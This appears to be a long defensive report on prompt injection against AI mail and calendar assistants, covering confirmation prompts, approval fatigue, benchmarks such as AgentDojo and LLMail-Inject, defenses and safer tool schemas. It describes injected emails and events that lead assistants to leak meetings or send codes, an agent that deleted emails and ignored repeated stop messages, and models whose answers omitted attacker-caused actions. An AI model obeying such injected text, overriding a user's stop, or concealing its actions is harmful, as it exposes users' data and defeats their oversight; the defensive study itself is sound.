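New time:     Thursday, December 10, 3 p.m.
Guests:       dana@example.com
Notification: Google Calendar will email all guests

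[Move]   [Don't move]
```

The notification line reflects Google's default setting, which the model did not supply, so a box that listed only the model's arguments would omit that email. If the call also changed the event's description, the box would need to show the new text and who can read it, because Miggo's attack copied private meetings into that field. The host application should also check the event again just before it runs the call, because somebody may have added a guest while the question was on the screen.

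### Letting the model answer for the user

Proton Bridge MCP is a connector for Proton Mail accounts. Its sending tools run only if the call contains `confirmed=true`, which the model should add only after showing the user the recipient, subject and body. In Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), the connector's author calls this "a speed bump and not a wall", because a model thoroughly misled by an email could set the flag itself.

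A `confirmed=true` argument does not stop an attacker, because the server cannot tell whether a person saw the message. This is an example of the confused deputy problem. The flag does help when a model would otherwise send an email too soon, since it adds a step at which the model should show the email to the user. Protection against an attacker depends on a separate rule about which recipients the server will accept.

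A connector's developer has difficulty asking the user for confirmation in the chat window, because that window belongs to the host application. The connector can still ask somewhere the model can't reach, as Zapier did when it required confirmation from the signed-in user.

An assistant that asks "Shall I send it?" in the chat and waits for a "yes" has a similar weakness if the model decides what counts as a yes. In several of the attacks on Gemini, it made the harmful call after the user replied to an answer about something else. Only a button that the host application controls ties the user's reply to a particular call.

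An approval button doesn't help much if the text above it is wrong. A model that has proposed an email to a stranger can also write "Tell Dana about the new time" as the summary, and the user would then approve the email thinking it was going to Dana. The host application can avoid this by showing text copied directly from the tool call. It also has to put the important parts where people will see them. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the tester had to click "Details" to read the exact email before clicking "Allow", a step many people will skip.

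### An instruction lost in a large inbox

A confirmation requirement can fail even without an attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts as quoted by Willison (2026). The agent began deleting mail without asking.

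The same routine had worked for Yue on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was much bigger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, OpenClaw condenses the earlier parts, a step developers call compaction. Yue says her instruction was lost in this step.

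A screenshot from Meta's AI alignment director shows her asking the OpenClaw agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then telling it three times, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, to stop. The agent carried on, so she ran to the computer and ended the processes by hand. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers later told her OpenClaw's code recognizes the plain message "stop". All three of her messages contained other words.

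OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its public record of AI incidents, describes an agent that ignored a critical safety rule and deleted hundreds of emails. If Yue's explanation is correct, "ignored" is slightly inaccurate, because the rule was no longer in the model's input. The requirement for her approval was a sentence in the chat. The program that deleted the emails never checked whether she had approved, and compaction would not have removed such a check.

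Afterward, the agent said it would save her request as a permanent rule. Tom's Hardware notes that the file it used for this survives compaction. This keeps the rule from being lost, but the rule is still text that the model has to follow.

Even a proper confirmation prompt would have needed careful design in this case. The agent was running general commands on the computer, including one meant to loop until all the old mail was deleted. A prompt that displayed the command would have been accurate but nearly useless to most people. The user needs to see how many messages will be deleted and which ones, so the host application needs a deletion tool that takes a list of messages.

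### Approval by habit

People who see the same question all day stop reading it. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these percentages alone don't prove that anyone was careless.

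The August article describes a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run regardless of what the tester clicked.

| Who reviewed the command | Stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
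| Human testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Anthropic's automated check | 937 (89%) |
| Either of them | 943 (90%) |

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They caught only six that the automated check had missed, so asking a person as well would have added very little.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, though, and Anthropic published the result to support its decision to ask users less often. Email also differs from code because a user who wanted to write to Dana needs no expertise to notice a stranger's address. The mistake may be harder to catch with an automated check, since whether an email is right depends on what the user wanted. The 13.6% figure should not be read as an estimate for email, but the decline over a long session probably applies to any repeated question.

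Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual requests. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, but the gap suggests that they do read a question when it is rare and concerns something they care about.

Users also turn off approval requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a ChatGPT user describes approving every update to their Notion pages and asks for a way to allow them permanently. Permanent approval seems reasonable for changes to a project's status, but for email it would cover messages that nobody has written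 yet.

### What current assistants do by default

Vendors have responded to this problem in different ways, and some of the defaults changed in the past few months.

| Product | Default before sending an email | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gmail MCP server | Can't send, only draft | Nobody, as there is no send tool |
| ChatGPT | May ask or refuse, depending on the risk | User or workspace administrator |
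| ChatGPT workspace agents | A person approves | The agent's author |
| Claude outside Auto mode | Asks each time | Organization's owner, on Team and Enterprise plans |
| Claude in Auto mode | An automated check decides whether to ask | User, by choosing Manual |
| Mistral's Work | Asks each time | Not stated |

Claude became able to send Gmail messages in August 2026, with user approval required by default, according to TechRadar. On October 22, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In Auto mode, Claude can send, reply and forward without asking unless a check flags the action or the organization requires approval. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* warns that the check "can miss risky actions" and explains how to go back to approving each one. An earlier version of Anthropic's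 guide to its browser extension sensibly advised users to stay close, or consider manual approval, for "messages sent as you", but most people never change a default.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four permission levels, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". The default level lets low-risk actions run and may ask the user about riskier ones or refuse them. The document's examples of actions that may need review include sending an email or an invitation. For some personal accounts, the approval card can include an "Always allow" option, but not for actions that require additional safety review. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that companies build in ChatGPT need human approval by default for any action that changes something.

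According to *Safety and approvals*, from the French AI company Mistral, the company's agent Work stops to ask the user for approval before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system.

These defaults mostly cover actions that change something. Reading usually needs no approval, because being asked before every read would be unbearable. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* found Claude's Gmail reading tools set to "Always allow" in September. An attack like EchoLeak, which needed only reading, would therefore not trigger a request for approval.

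Users have a harder time reviewing actions when agents work in the background. ChatGPT can start a task when a new Gmail message arrives, and the task pauses if it needs approval. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September, use read-only tools to look for useful work while the user is away. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's example of a tester whose agent noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after he approved.

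In the Dana example, the user already knew who should get the email. The tester had asked for nothing, so he had to work out whether the invoice was real and the amount was correct. The criminals in Sublime's October report wanted an agent to forward a false invoice to accounts payable. Even if a confirmation showed that message accurately, a busy manager might approve it.

### When the answer leaves the action out

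If a tool call goes ahead without approval, the user's next chance to notice it is in the assistant's answer. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured in August how often that answer mentions an action an attacker caused.

They used AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated accounts and tools, and ran 949 combinations of a user's request and an attacker's goal. Of these, 560 were in an office setting with mail and a calendar. For each combination $i$, $s_i = 1$ if the model carried out the attacker's goal, and $a_i = 1$ if its final answer revealed this. The covert success rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded and went unmentioned:

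$$\text{CSR} = \frac{|\{i : s_i = 1,\ a_i = 0\}|}{949}$$

The overt success rate counts the successes that the answer did reveal, and the two add up to the attack success rate. Lee and colleagues tested an attack of their own, designed to go unmentioned, alongside older ones that were not. These are the results without any defense, for their attack and the strongest older one:

| Model | New attack: succeeded | New attack: unmentioned | Older attack: succeeded | Older attack: unmentioned |
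|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55% | 36% | 38% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 24% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 18% | 20% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 38% | 42% | 35% |

The older attack is more worrying for review after the fact, because the model's answers left out between half and about 80% of the actions it caused, even though nobody designed it to stay hidden. One defense blocked tool calls that didn't serve the user's request. This made both attacks much rarer, but the answers left out most of the actions that got through.

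All four models are old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current products. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer revealed the action. In the paper's own check, GPT-4o's judgments agreed well with those of human reviewers, but the reviewers did not check every defense. The tests also covered only single exchanges, and a user might notice something later in a longer conversation.

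As with Miggo's calendar leak, the record of sent emails has to come from the host application's log. A line under the answer such as "1 email sent to office@stranger.example" would tell the user about the email, but only after the stranger had received it.

### Drafts, delays and the trash

When a tool saves an email as a draft, the user decides whether to send it in a mail program they already know. The program shows the real recipient and text, and clicking send sends exactly that message. In the Proton Bridge MCP server, every sending tool accepts `draft=true`, which saves the message as a draft without requiring confirmation. Its developer says he uses drafts most days.

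That argument has the same weakness as `confirmed=true`, since a misled model can leave it out. Drafts are dependable protection only when the model cannot send. Google's server works this way, as does the `organise` setting in Proton Bridge MCP, which lets the assistant file, label and draft but gives it no sending tools. Microsoft's mail permissions can enforce the same limit. But the user then has to open every message, and someone who sends twenty drafts each morning may skim those too.

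Calendars have no close equivalent. An assistant can create a new event without guests and leave the user to invite them, but moving an existing meeting affects the guests immediately, so asking the user to confirm is the better choice.

Delayed sending suits messages that are too routine to ask the user about. The host application holds each email for, say, ten minutes and shows the user a list of pending emails with a cancel button. The model must not have a tool that shortens the wait. A user who is asleep while a background agent works can't cancel an email in time, but a stolen login code in it may still expire before the email is sent.

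Deletion is the easiest action to make reversible. The commands in Yue's screenshot moved messages to the trash, so she could probably get them back. A developer can guarantee this for Gmail by requesting no more than the `gmail.modify` scope. Restoring hundreds of emails is still tedious if the trash also holds mail the user deleted on purpose, so the host application should record which emails each call removed and offer to restore them together.

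Yue noticed immediately because she could see her inbox emptying. A misled model might instead move a single security alert from her bank to the trash, and she would have no reason to look for it unless the host application notified her.

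## How often attacks on mail and calendar tools succeed

Approval boxes, drafts and a recoverable trash folder limit the damage after a stranger's text has misled the model. An assistant needs them more when that happens often. Published attack success rates, the share of test attempts in which the attacker succeeds, range from zero to more than half. Much of the difference comes from how researchers run the tests.

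### A simulated office

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that researchers still use. Its "workspace" part simulates an office inbox, calendar and cloud drive with invented data, and gives the assistant 24 tools. It pairs each of 40 user requests, such as counting the day's appointments, with each of six attacker goals, such as getting a login code by email, to make 240 test cases.

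For each test, the program plants the attacker's instruction in an event, email or file that the assistant has to read to do what the user asked. In the Dana example, the instruction could go in the webinar's description. After the assistant finishes, ordinary software inspects the mailbox and calendar. The attack counts as a success only if the attacker's goal was achieved there, for instance if a sent email contains the code, so a call with a wrong recipient doesn't count. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to have a language model judge the outcome, because the planted instruction could mislead the judge too.

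The code also checks whether the assistant completed the user's request, because an assistant could be safe simply by refusing every call, which would make it useless to the user.

In 2024, the strongest attack with correct details about its target worked on GPT-4o in 48% of tests across AgentDojo's office, banking, travel and Slack settings. A simple defense, which made the model choose the tools it needed before it read any outside text, cut the success rate to 7.5%. An assistant that only has to summarize mail then has no sending tool for an attacker to use. The defense wouldn't help with Dana's meeting, which requires a sending tool. In 17% of the tests, the tools needed for the user's request were also enough to carry out the attack.

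*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used AgentDojo in May to test 13 models from six providers. AgentDojo had grown to more than 900 combinations by June, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The August study of actions that assistants leave out of their answers also used it. But AgentDojo's standard attacks are a few fixed templates, so we can learn little from them about an attacker who sees an attempt fail and tries again.

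### A public contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest with prize money for attacking a simulated email assistant. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts in two phases.

Each attempt was a single email. A simulated user then made a fixed request to the assistant, such as to summarize the ten latest messages. To succeed, the email had to reach the model, get past any active detector, and make the model send a specified text to a specified address. At the hardest level, that text had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. Contestants knew how the defenses worked and learned which steps each attempt had passed, but they couldn't see the model's answers.

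Most attempts in the first phase failed somewhere along the way:

| Stage reached | Emails |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 |
| Retrieved by the assistant | 362,000 |
| Missed by the detectors | 180,000 |
| Model called the email tool | 7,200 |
| Recipient was correct | 6,100 |
| Text was correct too | 3,000 |

About 0.8% of all attempts succeeded. Detectors flagged another 21,400 emails that had produced the correct tool call. If those had counted, the success rate would have been about 6.6%. The flagged emails also led to a tool call much more often (19%) than the ones that got through (4%). Contestants apparently found it hard to write an email that would trigger a tool call without alerting a detector.

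The 0.8% is not the chance that a criminal's email will work, because many of the attempts were experiments by the same few hundred teams. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the teams that tried a level eventually beat it. These are the results for GPT-4o mini at the hardest level:

| Defense | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Classifier that looks for injected text | 60% |
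| Marking outside text and telling the model not to obey it | 53% |
| Detector that reads the model's internal activity | 44% |
| Second language model as judge | 32% |
| All of them together | 17% |

About one team in six extracted the forecast even with every defense on. The organizers then strengthened the defenses for the second phase, which used only the two easier levels, and no team succeeded against GPT-4o mini with all the defenses on.

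The classifier did badly because ordinary work email is full of instructions. In a later test on first-phase emails that had triggered the email tool, two versions of the classifier caught only 60% and 68%, while the judge caught 99.4%. In the contest, GPT-4o mini was harder to mislead when it read two emails than when it read ten, which also supports the case for read tools that return less.

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the emails on other models and counted unauthorized tool calls. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. Attackers who adapt to a defense succeed more often than fixed tests suggest. On earlier tests of agents, attacks on GPT-5 had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, was 32%, compared with under 5% on AgentDojo.

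Newer models did better against a smaller set of attacks. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new emails based on patterns from the contest, and 10 of them (2%) worked on GPT-5.2. On the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, 90 (18%) worked, so a developer who picks a cheaper model to sort mail may give up a good deal of protection. Nobody refined these emails after they failed, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often against both models.

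### What the developers report

Developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The 2026 figures below come from tests of coding, screen control, browsing and mixed tools, so they are only indirect evidence of how often attacks on a mailbox succeed.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
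| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, safeguards off | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |
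| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% |

The Opus 4.6 results, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February card, show that a single percentage is a poor measure of how well a model resists attacks. The model resisted every attack in a coding environment, but attacks succeeded in most cases when it controlled a screen and the attacker had 200 tries. The safeguards helped, but the setting made a bigger difference.

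The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures for the two later Claude models. No attack succeeded in the 129 browsing scenarios, which is impressive, but the true rate could still be above zero. A model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 129 tests about 27% of the time, if the tests were independent.

OpenAI reports separate success rates for direct attacks, which come from the user, and indirect attacks, which are in material the model reads. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August update to the card put the success rate of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol at about 0.05%. Indirect attacks, the kind that matter for mail, succeeded about 75 times as often. The model's other two versions, Terra and Luna, had indirect rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. TechRepublic notes that these rates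 come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the probability of a breach in real use.

Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 appeared on September 1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on September 3. The table therefore shows the trend during the year, and the newest models may well do better. In a note on its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies to a perfect score against injection.

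### Checks outside the model

A host application can also add checks between the model and the tools. Researchers tested the following three on AgentDojo. The success rates in the first and last rows are for AgentDojo's strongest attack, and those in the middle row are for the attack that Mou and colleagues used.

| Defense | What it inspects | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
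| Tool-result parsing | Each result, before the model reads it | 26.5% → 0.5% | 61.9% → 48.5%, without attacks |
| ToolSafe | The request, the history and the proposed call | 56.2% → 1.2% | 26.9% → 42.8%, during attacks |
| AgentVisor | The request, the proposed call and a cleaned history | 45.1% → 0.7% | 85% → 85%, without attacks |

Comparing the rows doesn't show which defense works best. ToolSafe and AgentVisor both protected an assistant built on GPT-4o, but without a defense, the attack success rates differ by 11 percentage points because the researchers set up their assistants and attacks differently.

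*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) introduces tool-result parsing. Before a tool runs, a language model specifies the data and format the tool should return. After the tool runs, the model extracts only that data from the result. If the assistant needs an event ID and Dana's address, the vendor's description of office chairs does not reach the next step. When the assistant has to read a long text in full, such as an email to summarize, a second check tests whether the text by itself triggers a tool call and, if so, removes the part that triggered it.

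The method substantially reduces the number of tasks the assistant completes. On gpt-oss-120b, the model in the table, the assistant completed about a fifth fewer tasks than before. On Qwen3-32B, completed tasks fell from 83.5% to 45.4%, partly because the second check also deleted harmless information. Yu and colleagues also say that their method misses attacks that only swap a value. If a message gives a false address for a doctor whom the user wants to pay, the method misses it because the address has the right format and the user did ask for the tool. The call to `office@stranger.example` instead of Dana would pass for the same reason. CaMeL, a design that tracks the source of each argument, is meant for cases like this.

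Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a separate model to check every tool call before it runs. If the model flags a call as unsafe, it explains the problem and the assistant can choose another action. This is why the assistant completed more of its tasks during attacks than it did undefended. When the same model stopped the assistant instead, attacks succeeded about as rarely (just under 1% of the time), but the share of tasks completed fell to 20.8%.

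ToolSafe's figures cover tasks under attack, so they don't measure how often it would interrupt ordinary work. Its results on recorded AgentDojo calls give some idea. The published accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 64 of 868 safe calls, or 7%. With three tool calls per request, as in the Dana example, that would interrupt roughly one request in five if the errors were independent. An interruption is less disruptive with ToolSafe than with a system that abandons the task, but the user still has to wait.

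*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a second model the user's request, the proposed tool call and a short record of earlier calls, but no raw emails or event descriptions. The second model checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's request, and whether the arguments match the people and things the user named. If the call fails any of these checks, the assistant gets one chance to correct it. Ordinary tasks took about 1.4 times as long. The protection still depends on a language model's judgment, and on a record detailed enough to confirm Dana's address without including an attacker's words. Ying and colleagues tried attacks aimed at the second model and none succeeded, but most of their tests used well-known, hand-written attacks.

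In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a simple detector can usually identify from a model's internal activity when the model has just read an injected instruction, even if the model goes on to obey it. When the detector fired, they added a short warning to the start of the model's reasoning. On Qwen3.5-27B, this cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to 0%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 92.4% to 89.7%. The attacks took place in the banking and travel settings, so it is unclear how well the method works for mail. It also requires access to the model's internals, which developers who use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through an API don't have.

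### Five hundred emails

Success rates of around 1% sound low, but sending email is cheap. If each message succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ messages succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of 500 messages independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%. At 0.1% per message, it is still 39.4%. This lower rate is close to the best general result above, Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts, which is about 0.13% per attempt under the same assumption.

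The assumption that each email succeeds or fails independently is doubtful, because copies of one email sent to users of the same assistant go through the same model and filter. Suppose that one of 100 possible emails always works and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is 1%. If an attacker picks one at random and sends 500 copies, the chance of any success is 1%, not the 99.3% that independence would give, but if the chosen email works, all 500 copies succeed. Real messages fall somewhere between this example and full independence.

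Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. If each try had an independent 17.8% chance of success, a breach within 200 tries would be practically certain, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Putting an average rate from a mixed set of tests into the formula can therefore greatly overstate the danger.

The success rate per attempt can understate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure raises the odds for the next message. In the LLMail-Inject contest, teams that eventually beat the classifier failed an average of 89 times first, and those that beat the language model judge failed an average of 506 times. Once an email works, the attacker can send it to thousands of people before anyone updates the filter. But real criminals get much less feedback than the contestants did, and a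 mail provider that notices a burst of similar messages can block the rest.

Whether a company should let an assistant send mail unsupervised depends on more than the attack success rate. Even a 1% rate may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a misplaced newsletter, but if one successful attack could leak a password-reset link, the total number of hostile messages matters as much as the rate.

### Few recorded victims

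Despite these successful tests, little real harm has been documented. The injection attacks that researchers demonstrated on Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini have no publicly known victims. The clearest case of damage to a real mailbox, the loss of Summer Yue's emails, involved no attacker.

OWASP found a similar gap when it compiled its 2026 list of risks. Prompt injection ranked lower by incident count than in the opinion of OWASP's experts.

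One explanation is that the danger is lower than the demonstrations suggest. A real attack has to reach the right user, get past the filters, mislead the model and find a useful tool, and many attempts in the contest failed at one of these steps. Criminals can also use ordinary phishing, which works well whichever assistant the victim uses. Experts hear a great deal about new attacks and may overrate them.

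The other explanation is that victims seldom notice a leak, and until recently attackers had little to gain from one. A company that finds an account broken into may never connect it to an email that nobody opened, and incident counts include only what somebody detected, understood and reported. Assistants that can send mail without asking have also only recently become common.

Victims of large fraudulent payments tend to complain, so if injected emails were regularly causing such payments, some cases would probably have become public by now. People don't report information theft they haven't noticed, so we can infer very little from the lack of reports about how often it happens. Vendors could reduce the uncertainty by searching their logs for tool calls that followed a stranger's message and sent data somewhere the user had never written to, and publishing how many they found.

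## Designing safer mail and calendar tools

The design of mail and calendar tools determines what a misled model can do. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells plugin developers to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), filters can't catch every injection because the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Developers should therefore expect the model to eventually propose the most harmful call that its tools accept.

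### One command becomes four tools

`mail_command`, the invented tool that takes a single line of text, accepts some very bad calls:

```json
{"name": "mail_command",
 "description": "Searches, reads, writes, sends and deletes mail. Always ask the user before sending.",
 "inputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {"command": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["command"]}}
```

The host application can't easily ask for approval only when this tool is about to send, because it would have to interpret the command first. OpenAI's *Define tools* recommends separating reads from writes, and splitting operations that differ in their permissions, risks or need for confirmation. For mail, this gives four tools:

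```json
[{"name": "search_mail",
  "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "words":  {"type": "string", "maxLength": 80},
      "sender": {"type": "string", "format": "email"},
      "after":  {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
      "before": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}},
    "additionalProperties": false}},
 {"name": "read_message",
  "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
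    "properties": {
      "message_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^msg_[a-z0-9]{12}$"}},
    "required": ["message_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false}},
 {"name": "create_draft",
  "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":      {"type": "array", "minItems": 1, "maxItems": 5,
                  "items": {"type": "string", "format": "email"}},
      "subject": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[^\\r\\n]{1,150}$"},
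      "body":    {"type": "string", "maxLength": 5000}},
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"],
    "additionalProperties": false}},
 {"name": "send_draft",
  "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "draft_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^dr_[a-z0-9]{12}$"}},
    "required": ["draft_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false}}]
```

The new schemas leave out several arguments that mail tools often have:

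| Argument | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `command` | Remove | One string could search, send or delete |
| `words` | Keep, up to 80 characters | People search by topic; the server treats the words as a value, never as query code |
| `sender`, `after`, `before` | Keep, each with its own type | They cover most searches without a query language |
| Number of results | Remove | The server always returns at most 20 |
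| `message_id` | Narrow to a fixed pattern | The server looks it up in the user's mailbox and never uses it as a file name |
| `to` | Narrow to five addresses | The server also checks that the user has written to each one before |
| Cc and Bcc | Remove | The user can see every recipient in one list |
| Sender's address | Remove | The server fills in the user's own |
| `subject` | Narrow to one line | A line break could add a header |
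| `body` | Narrow to plain text | HTML could hide words from a user who checks the draft |
| Attachments | Remove | A file could carry private data out |
| `draft_id` | Keep as the only argument for sending | The recipients and text come from the saved draft |

There is no tool for deleting mail. If users need one, the developer can add a tool that moves a listed set of messages to the trash.

The schema can't enforce all of this. In the version of JSON Schema that Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses by default, `format` is normally only an annotation, so a validator may accept a string that isn't an email address. MCP requires servers to validate every tool input, and the server's code should also compare `to` with the user's past recipients. That comparison should count only mail that the user wrote or approved. Otherwise, a single unauthorized message would add its recipient to the accepted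 list.

If the vendor's event description now misleads the model into drafting an email to `office@stranger.example`, the server refuses the call and creates no draft. Model Context Protocol advises returning validation errors to the model so it can correct the call and try again, which is sensible for a mistyped date. For a refused recipient, the error message should tell the user how to permit the address in the settings, and the model must have no tool that changes those settings.

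Search results need limits too. `search_mail` could return each message's ID, sender and date, and include the subject only if the user has written to that sender, since some of the attacks on Gemini were in subject lines. MCP lets a developer declare an output schema. The server must conform to it and the host application should check that it does, so a later version of the tool that started returning message text could fail the check. However, finding a new supplier's invoice may take several extra reads because the search would omit its subject.

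`send_draft` can't change the recipients or text of a draft. The server has to check who owns the draft, as with any handle. Model Context Protocol also advises using IDs that don't reveal their structure and stating in the tool's description how long a draft lasts. To get approval, the server can answer the call with an `input_required` result, which includes a form for the host application to show. The host then repeats the call with the user's answer. This works only if a person fills in the form and the server refuses to send a draft that has changed since the user saw it. The specification also requires servers to limit how often the model can call tools. A cap of 20 sent drafts a day wouldn't affect most people and would slow down a worm.

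### Leaving the recipient out

OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. Its example is a refund tool that takes no parameters because the order number comes from an earlier menu.

The same idea suits the Dana request. Once the user has approved the new time for the budget review, the host application knows which event they mean and can offer a tool like this:

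```json
{"name": "draft_to_guests",
 "description": "Drafts an email to the guests of the event just moved.",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
   "properties": {"body": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 2000}},
   "required": ["body"],
   "additionalProperties": false}}
```

The code takes Dana's address from the calendar record, and the model has no field where it could enter a stranger's address. This is close to Hardy's capability, since the permission to write comes with the particular event. However, the developer has to build such a tool for each common task, and the tool doesn't protect the message body.

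A more general method keeps `to` but lists the acceptable addresses in the schema as an enum, a fixed set of values. OpenAI recommends enums for preventing invalid calls, and its strict mode would then keep the model from writing any other address. The host application has to add the list itself. An MCP server may vary its tools according to the caller's permissions, but not as a side effect of earlier calls on the same connection. Enums also become impractical for someone with 2,000 correspondents, because every address takes up space in the model's input.

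### Events that guests can read

A typical tool for creating events accepts anything the calendar accepts:

```json
{"name": "create_event",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "title":       {"type": "string"},
     "start":       {"type": "string"},
     "end":         {"type": "string"},
     "guests":      {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
     "description": {"type": "string"},
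     "visibility":  {"type": "string"}}}}
```

In Miggo's attack, Gemini wrote a summary of private meetings into the description of a new event that the attacker could see. A filter that looked for copied sentences might have missed it, since a summary need not repeat any sentence from the original events. It is easier to prevent the combination of guests and a long description by making two tools:

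```json
[{"name": "create_private_event",
  "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title":       {"type": "string", "maxLength": 100},
      "start":       {"type": "string", "format": "date-time"},
      "minutes":     {"type": "integer", "minimum": 5, "maximum": 1440},
      "description": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 2000}},
    "required": ["title", "start", "minutes"],
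    "additionalProperties": false}},
 {"name": "create_meeting",
  "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title":   {"type": "string", "maxLength": 60},
      "start":   {"type": "string", "format": "date-time"},
      "minutes": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 5, "maximum": 480},
      "guests":  {"type": "array", "minItems": 1, "maxItems": 20,
                  "items": {"type": "string", "format": "email"}}},
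    "required": ["title", "start", "minutes", "guests"],
    "additionalProperties": false}}]
```

Both tools keep the start time but replace the end time with a length in minutes, so an event can't finish before it begins. Neither has a `visibility` argument, because the server marks every new event as private. In Google Calendar this hides the details from colleagues who can only view the calendar, but guests still see everything, so `create_meeting` has no description argument. Users who want an agenda type it into the calendar themselves, or the host application copies it from their chat message without passing it through the model.

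The server accepts a guest only if their address is in the user's contacts. The contact list must contain only people the user has chosen to add, not everyone who has ever sent an invitation. This rule does not protect against an attacker the user knows.

If an update tool later adds Dana to a private event, she can read a description that the model wrote for the user alone. The server should refuse to add guests to an event that has a description, or show the user the description before adding them.

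A 60-character title can still hold a login code or a dial-in PIN. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes fixed schemas and enums as a way to remove the free-text channels that attackers use, but says that some risk remains. Few people would accept a calendar that limited meeting titles to a fixed list, so titles will probably remain free text, and the user has to check the title before the invitation goes out.

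### When to combine tools

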